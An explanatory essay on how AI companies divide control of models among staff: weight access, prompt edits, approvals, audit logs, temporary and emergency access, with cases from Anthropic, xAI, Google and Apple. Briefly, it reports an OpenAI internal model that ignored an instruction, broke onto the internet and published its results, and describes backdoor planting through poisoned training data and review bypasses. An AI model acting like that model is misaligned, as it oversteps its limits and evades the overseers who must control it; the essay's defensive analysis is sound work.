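# Dividing operational control of a complex AI system among several people: split access, fragmented knowledge and the problem of audit

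## What it takes to run an AI system, and which parts can be divided

A company that runs a powerful AI model rarely gives one employee full control of it. One team stores the files that make up the model, another writes the instructions it follows in public, and someone else keeps the records of who did what. These are all parts of operational control, the practical ability to run, change, copy or stop a system, regardless of who has formal authority over it. Companies divide this control because one person who held all of it could take the model, alter it and then erase the records. But dividing control also scatters knowledge of the system, so a fault or fraud may involve several people's work without any of them seeing all of it.

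Permissions are the main way to divide control of an AI system. A permission is a right to perform one kind of action or read one kind of information, and software or a lock enforces it.

### The powers involved

The power that matters most for theft is the ability to copy the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They determine what the model does, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand word fragments. The thief can also remove the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)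 found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly.

People can use a model without being able to copy it. Most work can go through software that passes questions in and answers out without giving users the weights file. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, therefore ask companies to count separately the staff who can query an internal model, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), access its weights, or use versions with reduced safety filters. Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how small the group with access to the weights has to be. Some wanted it cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

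People who can change the training code or the training data can alter what the next model does without touching the finished file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry most about poisoned data, meaning examples that someone plants to give the model a hidden behaviour. They cite work at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that stays inactive until triggered) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders can try this by posting text on the public web, which the company's internal permissions can't prevent. Later stages of training mostly use private data, however, so an attacker there usually needs inside access. An insider can also study the filters that screen the data and write examples that get past them.

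Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives a deployed model before any user speaks to it, is a faster way to change the model's behavior than retraining. Safety filters, which block certain requests or answers, can also be changed without retraining. Researchers who test models often work with versions that have no such guardrails.

Approving a change is a separate power from making one, and it works as a check only if the person making the change cannot skip approval. At about 3:15 a.m. one day in May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the live prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it gave a set response on a political topic. xAI admitted in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change had circumvented its existing code review process for prompts. Newsday reported that xAI promised new measures so that employees "can't modify the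 prompt without review". This suggests that the review had until then been a procedure that the software did not enforce.

Control over permissions and control over the audit log affect all the other powers. Whoever grants permissions decides who holds the other powers. An audit log is a record of who did what and when, ideally one that the people recorded in it cannot alter. Anyone who can alter it can hide a copied file or an unapproved edit. Banerjee and Aarne ask for tamper-proof logging, and RAND calls for protecting the monitoring logs in hardware at the fourth of its five security levels, which should withstand most ordinary operations by leading state hackers.

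Somebody also has to be able to stop the system. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use after, among other incidents, it ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the company kept the model offline until researchers had improved its safeguards, then resumed using it internally. No law required the pause, and one employee said it slowed the company's own research. Whoever is responsible for stopping the system has to be free to do so even when it delays other work.

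### Acting, reading, understanding and answering for it

Most of these are permissions to act. A company can also divide permission to read, understanding of the system, and responsibility for what the system does. Dividing one of these four does not necessarily divide the others, though it is easy to assume that it does.

A company can limit who is able to act on a system while still letting many people read about how it works, as OpenAI's handling of its code shows. The company kept most of its code in a single repository and the model weights elsewhere. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, anyone with access to the code could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls,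 and that the shared one does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models. Even if that is right, an engineer who could not have copied a model could have learned a good deal about how the company builds one.

A company can close an engineer's account on their last day, but the engineer keeps what they have understood. A model's architecture contains much less information than its weights, and many researchers and engineers need to know it for their work. RAND researchers note that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Such knowledge is valuable in itself. Later RAND research found that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is one reason some organisations keep know-how in compartments open only to a listed group who need it.

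A person can also have permission to approve a change without understanding it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions with software tools, now write more than 90% of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase. People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions at the leading companies, but the paper quotes an industry admission that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The record of such a change shows an author and an approver, but if the approver has not followed the code, the approval adds little beyond a second name.

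Responsibility may lie with other people still. In February 2025, three months before the night-time edit, Grok briefly refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had pushed the change to the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, as Fortune (2025) reported. The employee had the access needed to make the change and was blamed for it. But other people had set up the system that let one employee rewrite the live prompt alone, and the posts that Fortune quoted did not address this.

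### What division should guard against

Much of the worry concerns insiders. An insider here is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose account an outsider has taken over. Account takeover is a practical concern. The Reuters report says that in July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used a rival company's model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository, and the software treated them as staff.

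The evidence is firmest for theft by an insider. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, while secretly working with two technology companies based in China. The secrets concerned the chips and software of Google's supercomputing data centres. In a more recent case, still unproven, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room that they say the engineer had no authority to enter. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights or source code,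 according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Neither case depended on the power to copy weights, so tighter control of that power would probably not have prevented either.

Sabotage needs different permissions, mainly over training. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of one of its models. According to Chinese social media posts described by Fortune (2024), a trainee injected code and altered parameters on a group of the company's processors. ByteDance maintained that neither the project nor its business suffered (Lv, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*). The damage is hard to judge from outside. The intern worked on the team whose training run he disrupted, so a rule that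 only kept other teams out would not have stopped him.

The next danger is misuse by the people in charge, which doesn't fit the usual model of a company guarding against its staff. Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior executives often have the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the reviews meant to catch them. An executive might, for example, have a model trained to secretly serve that executive's interests. No AI company is known to have done this. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as precedents, which show that concentrated power can defeat internal checks but not that it will do so at an AI company. They also note that junior engineers pose a risk because they have hands-on access to data and weights and attract less notice than executives. Delaney and colleagues count as misuse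 any use of a strong internal model by someone inside the company for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Honest error may well be the most common of the four. Delaney and colleagues record at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and training that rewards or punishes it can make it a poorer guide to what the model is doing. The incidents affected three models, and for one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was unsure how much the mistake had changed the final model's reasoning. The xAI employee's edit in February 2025 also seems to have been an honest error, since the employee thought it would help.

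These dangers call for different kinds of division. The risk of theft is a reason to let fewer people see how the system works, but a second person can catch a mistake only by seeing and understanding what the first has done. Guarding against misuse by an executive requires a checker who is independent enough to refuse the boss. Security engineers have standard tools for parts of the problem, notably least privilege (each person gets only the permissions the job needs) and separation of duties (different people must carry out the steps of a sensitive task). Both tools control permissions, but they don't ensure that anyone understands the system or takes responsibility for it.

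### Five administrators

These questions are easier to follow in a small invented example, in which five administrators run one model. The example covers five powers: copying the weights (W), changing the live prompt (P), approving a change (R), altering the logs (L) and granting permissions (G). It leaves out training and the stop switch to keep the sums short.

| Administrator | W: copy weights | P: change live prompt | R: approve a change | L: alter logs | G: grant permissions |
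|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| Ben | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Chloe | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Dev | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Eli | – | – | – | – | yes |

Nobody in the table holds more than two of the five powers. Whether that makes the model safe depends on what these people can do together and how much each knows about the parts the others run. Real companies, with far more people and permissions, must also work out when dividing access makes a system safer and when it leaves nobody able to understand or check it.

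## Dividing permissions so that no one can act alone

Besides least privilege and separation of duties, security engineers use multi-party authorisation to keep one person from misusing a computer system. It holds up a single action until two or more people have approved it. All three rules are decades older than today's AI models and come from work on banks, armies and shared computers.

### Where the rules come from

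In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also expected it to shorten investigations, since fewer programs could have caused any given misuse. Their example was the military need-to-know rule, which limits what people may read, so the principle has always covered reading as well as acting.

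The same paper describes separation of privilege, which it credits to the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" will open it. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) cites this passage as the first mention of separation of duties in computer security. The two-key lock is arguably closer to multi-party authorisation, since both keyholders take part in the same action.

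Separation of duties in the stricter sense comes from business. Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper on the differences between commercial and military security placed it "at the heart of fraud and error control". Their example, which Li and colleagues retell, is a purchase in four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the goods that arrive, and authorising payment. Software can check that the four records agree, but not that any goods reached the warehouse. A clerk who makes all four records can therefore make false ones that agree, but if different people make them, the fraud needs an accomplice. Training an AI model has a similar gap, because software can confirm that a data file is complete and correctly formatted without detecting that its author designed it to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

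In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now lists the three rules as numbered controls in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. AC-6, least privilege, allows people and software only the access their assigned tasks require. AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and set permissions to match. NIST adds that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, and that organisations should check for conflicts across all their systems, since one can span several. AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating these people to make collusion harder.

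The catalogue leaves each organisation to choose which commands need two approvals, and many may choose none. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, which reflects the catalogue as of May 2026, lists what the US government's cloud security programme asks of providers. AC-5 and AC-6 apply to Class C and Class D services, but no class has dual authorization in its baseline. A provider can therefore meet the access-control baseline while letting a single administrator run highly sensitive commands.

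### How the rules differ

A company can follow any one of these rules and break the other two. Suppose a small firm's only prompt engineer writes, approves and publishes every change to the live prompt and also keeps the log. If those tasks are the engineer's job, the firm satisfies least privilege, because the engineer has only the permissions the job requires. But the firm breaks the other two rules, because one person carries out every step and nobody else approves anything.

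At another firm, one employee prepares the training data and a different employee starts the training run. The software stops each from doing the other's step, so the firm has separated their duties. But both can copy the model weights, which neither job requires, and neither needs approval to perform their own step.

A firm could require two engineers to approve any copying of the weights, the kind of two-party control that Anthropic has adopted for its own weights, and still violate least privilege and separation of duties. It would violate least privilege if engineers who never work with the weights could request or approve copies. It would violate separation of duties if the same engineer could prepare the training data and start the training run.

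The difference matters most for theft. Stealing a model takes only one power, copying the weights, so giving different powers to different people doesn't prevent it. In the five-administrator example, Ana can copy the weights alone however the other powers are assigned. The company has to require a second person to approve the copying. Dividing powers can help against a hidden change to the live prompt, because that takes several steps, which can be given to different people.

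### Separation by role and separation by item

A company that wants different people to write and approve prompt changes can arrange this in two ways. Under static separation, nobody may hold both permissions, so Dev might write changes and Chloe approve them, but never the reverse. Under dynamic separation, both people may hold both permissions, but neither may use both on the same change. If Dev writes a change, Chloe has to approve it, and the next day they may swap roles. The software keeps a history of each change and checks it before allowing the next step.

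Static separation is easier to enforce, because the software needs only a list of who holds which permissions. Dynamic separation suits small teams. If three people hold both permissions, any two of them can release a change while the third is away, whereas a team with a single approver has to wait for that person to return. Some businesses also use dynamic separation. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, described one such policy that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves.

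Static separation can fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who orders goods, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can now approve payment for his own order. Similarly, an engineer who writes a prompt change on Friday and joins the approvers on Monday could approve their own change. The company can cancel the engineer's unfinished changes before the move, or keep a history of them, which amounts to dynamic separation for those items.

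The term "separation of duties" often refers to a weaker rule as well. Many companies assign permissions through roles, which are bundles of permissions that go with a job. The American standard for such systems defines "dynamic separation of duty" as a rule that stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in one session. The user can still log out, log in again under the other role and finish the task alone. Li and colleagues conclude that this rule serves least privilege and does not enforce separation of duties. Readers of a company's security documents therefore need to check which rule the term refers to.

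### Counting the people a task needs

Li and colleagues turned static separation into a precise condition. A policy lists the *n* permissions that a sensitive task needs, together with a number *k*, the fewest people who should be able to complete it. They write this as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, where 1 < k ≤ n.

An organisation satisfies the policy if no group of *k* − 1 people holds all *n* permissions between them. For the purchase, one policy might list all four permissions with *k* = 3, and another only ordering and payment with *k* = 2. A task that needs a single permission, such as copying weights, cannot have such a policy, because *k* would have to be larger than *n*.

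Their worked example shows how easily a company can break such a policy by accident. Alice has the warehouse and finance roles, so she can check goods and authorise payments. Bob has the accounting role, which lets him handle invoices, and the quality control role, which also lets him order goods. Neither of them can both order and pay, so the company satisfies the policy with *k* = 2. But together they hold all four permissions, which breaks the policy with *k* = 3, and this would be hard to guess from their job titles.

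Checking whether one particular group breaks a policy is easy and can be done by pooling its members' permissions and comparing them with the list, but there may be too many groups to check. In a company of 1,000 people, a policy with *k* = 2 requires checking 1,000 individuals. With *k* = 3 there are 499,500 pairs, with *k* = 4 about 166 million groups of three, and with *k* = 6 more than 8 trillion groups of five.

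There are often shortcuts for a particular company, but Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof relies on set covering, which was already known to be hard. This is the problem of deciding whether *B* sets, chosen from a larger collection, can together include every item on a list. Let each item stand for a permission and each set for one person's permissions. If *B* sets cover the list, then the *B* people they represent can complete the task together, which breaks a policy with *k* = *B* + 1. A fast way to check every policy would therefore solve every set-covering problem quickly too. An auditor can prove that a policy fails by naming one group of fewer than *k* people who can complete the task, but there may be no comparably short proof that a policy holds.

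This is less serious for most companies because the simplest method takes exponentially longer only as *k* grows, and a policy that requires two or three people is usually manageable. Companies are more likely to run into trouble because they enforce their policies indirectly, by declaring certain pairs of roles incompatible. Software can quickly check whether anyone holds an incompatible pair, but checking whether the list of pairs achieves the intended policy is again coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two people. The answer can also change whenever someone adds a permission to a role. If one role comes to contain every permission the task needs, no list of incompatible roles can stop its holder from acting alone. Li and colleagues offer a practical approach, which translates the question into a form that existing logic-solving software handles well.

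### The power to grant permissions

This counting assumes that holding one permission never leads to another, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption fails when someone has the power to grant permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder had already raised this problem, using the example of a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could get at a file, one has to ask whether O'Hara has access to it, or can change who has access, or can change who may make that change, and so on. O'Hara's effective access is everything O'Hara could do by chaining permissions, including by granting themselves new ones. To find a group's effective access, one lists the permissions its members hold, adds any that those would let them obtain, and repeats until the list stops growing.

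In the five-administrator example, a hidden change to the live prompt requires three permissions: changing the prompt (P), approving the change (R) and altering the logs afterwards (L). Ben holds P and L, while Ana and Chloe each hold R, so Ben needs one accomplice. Under the permissions as assigned, the minimum is therefore two people. But Eli can grant permissions, so he can give himself P, R and L and make the hidden change alone, which reduces the effective minimum to one.

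Suppose the company notices that Ben holds two of the three powers and moves L from him to Eli. Ben and Dev now hold P, Ana and Chloe hold R, and only Eli holds L. The minimum on paper rises to three, but Eli can still grant himself P and R, so the effective minimum remains one. The move also gives Eli control of both access and logs, which NIST's guidance on AC-5 advises against.

The company then requires a co-signer for every grant. Eli can no longer act alone, but he needs only one willing colleague. If Chloe co-signs, Eli can give himself P and change the prompt, Chloe can approve the change with her own R, and Eli can clear the logs. Two people are enough in practice, although three would be needed on paper.

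| Arrangement | Minimum on paper | Effective minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ben can alter logs; Eli grants permissions alone | 2 | 1 |
| Eli can alter logs and grants permissions alone | 3 | 1 |
| Eli can alter logs; each grant needs one co-signer | 3 | 2 |
| Eli can alter logs; each grant needs two co-signers | 3 | 3 |

The effective minimum is either the number of people needed to assemble the powers on paper or the number who must agree before anyone gains a new power, whichever is smaller. The rule for granting permissions therefore limits how much protection any other rule can give. If a company divides a task among five roles, an administrator who can hand out all five can still do the task alone. Adding co-signers raises the effective minimum only until it reaches the minimum on paper. Even if every grant needed four co-signers, Ben, Chloe and Eli could make the hidden change with the powers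 they already have.

These sums also depend on each person having only one identity. Software can block people from approving their own changes, which would stop Eli from using both P and R on the same prompt. But he could get around this if he were able to create an account in another name or reset Chloe's password, and either would also give him a co-signer. The rule for grants therefore has to cover accounts too. FedRAMP's baseline requires approval for requests to create accounts, and Class C and Class D services must automatically audit account creation and modification.

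People can also gain new powers in ways that are easier to miss, because nobody describes them as granting permissions. NIST warns that when a program runs with more privileges than the person who starts it, that person may indirectly gain more access than the organisation assigned. Tools that deliver updates are a common example. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, considers a tool that logs in to a company's web servers to update their settings. If the tool has a general login, it can also shut the servers down, run a different program on them or read their data, and so can anyone who takes over its credentials. In the table's example, an engineer who maintained the tool for publishing prompts might hold P in practice without being listed in that column.

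Saltzer and Schroeder objected to systems that let the people at the top give themselves access to anything below them without any check. They noted that other institutions rarely work this way. A savings bank manager, for example, could pay a customer who had lost a passbook only after advertising the loss in the newspaper. They suggested that before changing someone's access, software could record who made the change, wait a day, wait until another person asked for the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated outsider, much like a court order. The co-signer in the example is the third of these. A day's delay would give Eli's colleagues time to notice the request, provided he couldn't erase it first, but it wouldn't require a second person to act.

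The company could also remove everyone's power to alter logs. NIST's catalogue includes controls for keeping audit records on write-once hardware and for storing them on a physically separate system. If none of the five can alter or replace the record, no combination of them can hide a change it captures. They could still make the change, but someone who read the log would find it.

### Temporary access

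Even a well-chosen permission is a risk while nobody is using it, because an intruder who takes over the account gets the permission too. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend granting some access only for as long as the work takes. Suppose a server running the model starts returning errors at night and Dev, who is on call, needs to restart it. He has no standing permission, so he has to ask.

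Dev's request starts with a reason. Google prefers a structured reason, such as an incident ticket number, because software can check it much more thoroughly than free text. The software can confirm that the ticket exists, belongs to Dev and concerns the server he wants to restart.

A second person then approves or refuses. Approval is worth more when the request covers one narrow action, such as restarting a named server, because the approver knows exactly what will happen. If the request is for a general login, the approver has to trust Dev with everything the login allows. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or someone standing over their desk. They advise companies not to build such a system until they have made sure that people can say no. Getting approvers to look closely at what they approve is a harder problem.

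Two approvers may also be less independent than they look. If they use the same kind of centrally managed computer, an intruder who can break into one machine can probably break into the other. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requester confirm the operation on a separate, hardened phone. This makes it harder for an outsider to act through a stolen workstation. It does not stop a dishonest insider, who will confirm the request, so they recommend also requiring a second person's approval.

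Once someone has approved the request, Dev gets permission for a limited time. It might last until the end of his shift, when the software withdraws it automatically. FedRAMP similarly requires software to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts in Class C and Class D after a set period.

The log should record what Dev did, when and under which ticket. A narrow permission also helps here, because an auditor can check an entry showing that he restarted a particular server against the ticket. If the entry shows only that he opened a general login session, the auditor learns almost nothing about what he did in it. Barrett and colleagues add that a determined insider can easily get around many tools meant to record such sessions.

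Staff who want access to a live Google service may have to give a justification and get someone's approval, according to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*. Google Cloud also sells a system for granting temporary access, and customers can let a software account or an AI agent approve requests after checking the ticket. This saves waiting for a colleague, but anyone who can write a convincing ticket, or change the software that checks it, then controls the second approval.

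Fine-grained permissions of this kind are hard to manage. Barrett and colleagues say a company should always be able to tell whether a given person has access to a given system, and who else does. This gets harder as the number of rules grows. Refusals are also hard to diagnose. A detailed explanation could help an attacker work out the rules, so the software may give no reason to a person with few privileges. An engineer with a legitimate task may then have to ask a support team why they were denied access, which takes time during an incident.

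### Emergency access

A bad update to the access system might lock out everyone, including the engineers who could repair it. Barrett and colleagues describe an emergency bypass for such failures, which Google calls "breakglass" after fire alarms kept behind glass.

Only a small group should be able to use the bypass, normally the team responsible for keeping the service running. If the failure affects the checks that Google makes on every network connection, an engineer from that team has to go to a specific room with extra physical locks. From there the engineer can bypass the authorisation system and repair it, while others monitor the use of the bypass. The team also tests the bypass regularly to make sure it will work in an emergency.

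Colleagues review emergency access afterwards. Google usually gives this job to the engineer's own team, which might go through the week's uses at its regular meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps using emergency access to open a system they have no reason to touch. Frequent use may also mean that the team lacks a safer tool for a routine job. Google leaves the search for outside intruders to a central group, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only one or two odd traces in each.

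If one engineer can open a bypass alone, the minimum number of people needed to act is effectively one again. Monitoring by others may deter misuse or reveal it later, but the engineer still doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Some companies may accept this so that they can recover from a failure. Others can require a second person even in an emergency, and Barrett and colleagues note that a broad form of two-person approval works well for unusual actions that no existing procedure covers.

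Whether an action should require two people depends on the harm a delay could cause. NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. It also describes an audited override of access controls for threats to life or critical operations, under conditions the organisation defines in advance. This supports letting one person shut down an AI model. Restarting the model is rarely as urgent, so it can usually wait for a second person's approval.

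### Systems without administrator access

A company can also take away the administrator's login. Under Google's version, called Zero Touch, engineers have no direct access to live systems and work through tools that make only predictable, controlled changes.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate the idea with the settings file of a web server. Someone with a general login can replace the file, but can also do nearly anything else on the machine. A narrow tool can only accept a new settings file, check it and restart the server. They rate the general login poor for both auditing and least privilege, and the narrow tool good for both. A separate system can also sign each file, so that someone who takes over the delivery tool can't use it to send a file of their own.

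The same design would work for a system prompt. In May 2025, someone at xAI made a change to Grok's live prompt that bypassed the company's review. A tool that accepted only text with a reviewer's signature would have prevented this, if it had been the only way to change the prompt. But Google Cloud explains that removing all access might not be viable, because the teams responsible for a service must be able to maintain it.

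Apple went further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. These servers have no remote login and no general tools for inspecting a machine while it runs. Apple designed them so that its staff would have no privileged way to reach users' data, even during an outage. Engineers receive only the kinds of logs and measurements Apple specified in advance. Apple also publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends its request only to servers that can prove cryptographically that they run a published version.

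This design protects users' requests from Apple's staff, which is a narrower aim than protecting a model from the people who build it. It probably makes unexpected faults harder to diagnose, since an engineer can't log in to look for something that nobody thought to measure. The people who approve and sign each new version of the software can still change what every server does, so they hold much the same position as Eli, and the number of them who must agree to a release limits how well the rest of the design can work. Apple publishes the software, which adds a check that Eli never faced, but that check depends on an outsider finding the problem in the code.

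## How AI companies divide access to models and live systems

Apple could shut its own administrators out of Private Cloud Compute because those servers only have to answer requests. A company that is still developing a model needs people who can reach the weights, the training code and the live service, so it has to decide who they are and whose approval they need. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies themselves. A promise to restrict access is weak evidence that a company has done so, and outsiders often learn more from an account of a failure than from a list of controls.

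### Anthropic's plans and controls

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published descriptions of its access rules since 2023. *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed that nobody should have persistent access to "production-critical environments", the systems that a live service depends on. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy the most advanced models, and thought that even young companies without large budgets could follow it. The company said of its own progress only that it "is implementing" two-party controls.

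In October 2024 Anthropic published a more detailed list of plans, which it called non-binding. It aimed to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the model weights by using multi-party authorisation and compulsory code review. Researchers would get tools for working without direct access to the weights. The company would also plant fake weights on its systems to detect anyone looking for the real ones.

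In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model and applied the protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls. Under two-party control, any employee who needs the model's weights must confirm their identity with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person to authorise the request. The permission expires automatically.

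This is close to the temporary access procedure that Barrett and colleagues recommend, and it makes a single stolen account much less useful. How well it protects against dishonest staff depends partly on how many people can make or approve requests, which the document doesn't specify. The document's two-party control is also narrower than the 2023 proposal, since it covers access to the weights but not every system involved in training and deployment.

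Anthropic described looser rules for code. In the repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, it required extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team responsible for the most critical parts. It used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

The control that Anthropic considered most experimental limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to steal. If they take up *S* bits and the limit is *r* bits per second, copying them out takes at least *S*/*r* seconds. For a model with two terabytes of weights, that is about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about six months at one megabit per second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would reduce these times to a quarter.

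The delay gives security staff a chance to notice the traffic and block it. It also helps against two colluding employees, who could get around two-party approval, as long as neither can raise the limit. But it does little to protect small secrets, such as a system prompt or a written account of a training method, which would pass through in moments. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

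Some people or systems could still get around some of the controls. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work, but didn't say what the exceptions and bypasses were. It also said that outside auditors had examined its initial design and suggested important improvements. Their review is useful evidence about the design, but it doesn't show how carefully employees approve one another's requests.

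Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls on the weights. A second employee must now approve access to weights "and other sensitive resources", which is broader than the 2025 description. Only company-managed devices with explicit approval can log in to systems that contain weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems refuse sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the request carries valid credentials. These last three controls hinder an outsider with a stolen password, but an employee at their own desk already has the right laptop, key and network. To guard against that employee, the company relies more on the second approver, the limits on outgoing data, restrictions on where anyone can store the weights, and monitoring.

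Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of its security content, the report again lists ten controls but redacts the caveats on six, without identifying which six. Those caveats could help a thief, but outsiders need them to judge whether two-party approval applies to everyone or has a large exception. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted report once the company's models cross a threshold for automating AI research. Before that, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a public or private review.

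### Two failures involving contractors

The August report also covers two failures at the companies that supply Anthropic with human feedback on its models' answers. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that let them query models outside their assigned work. They could query Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company learned about it from an outside tip.

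The contractors did not get any weights or customer data. Their key let them use the model but not copy it, which fits the idea that a company can allow one without the other. The incident provides little evidence about two-party control, since the contractors do not seem to have tried to reach the weights. However, a path into a restricted model stayed open until someone outside the company reported it.

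The second failure lasted much longer. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 until April 2026 traffic from the feedback suppliers ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. In that time, about 50,000 people vetted only by the suppliers exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with the models. Such filters were a central part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing.

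The setting had the same effect as letting one administrator both remove a safeguard and turn off its log, though nobody appears to have intended this. A company that divides those powers between people can lose the benefit if one switch controls both.

Other companies' practices are hard to compare with this record. OpenAI's statement that its most sensitive code sits in separate repositories with strict controls leaves out who can approve entry. Google's engineers have explained temporary access and Zero Touch in much more detail, but they were writing about Google's ordinary services before its Gemini models existed. Their account is good evidence that a large company can run such systems, but it does not establish who can copy Gemini's weights.

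### Who could edit Grok's prompt

The two changes to Grok's prompt in 2025 show what happens when a company has a review procedure that its software does not enforce. In February, an employee edited the prompt's instructions about sources critical of Musk and Trump. The edit went live without anyone's approval, and xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. In the terms used for the five administrators, the employee held P, the power to change the prompt, and did not need anyone with R, the power to approve.

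After an employee edited Grok's prompt in February, an xAI co-founder blamed the employee's unfamiliarity with the company's culture. That explanation did not address how to prevent another such edit. In May, someone got around xAI's review process and changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI would have closed that route if it had made review technically unavoidable after the February edit.

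xAI then made three promises, in the statement that VentureBeat reproduced. It would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The first is the only one that would prevent an unapproved edit. Publication lets outsiders notice a strange instruction, but only if the published text is what the live model receives. A monitoring team can only respond once Grok has started giving bad answers, though it might have shortened both incidents.

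Later events leave it unclear whether xAI kept the first promise. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, saying the update had restored old instructions and been live for 16 hours. Someone may well have reviewed the update but missed or misjudged its effect on Grok's instructions. Either way, text could reach the model without an edit to the main prompt. A company that wants to control who holds P has to find all such routes, including code that assembles the prompt from several pieces.

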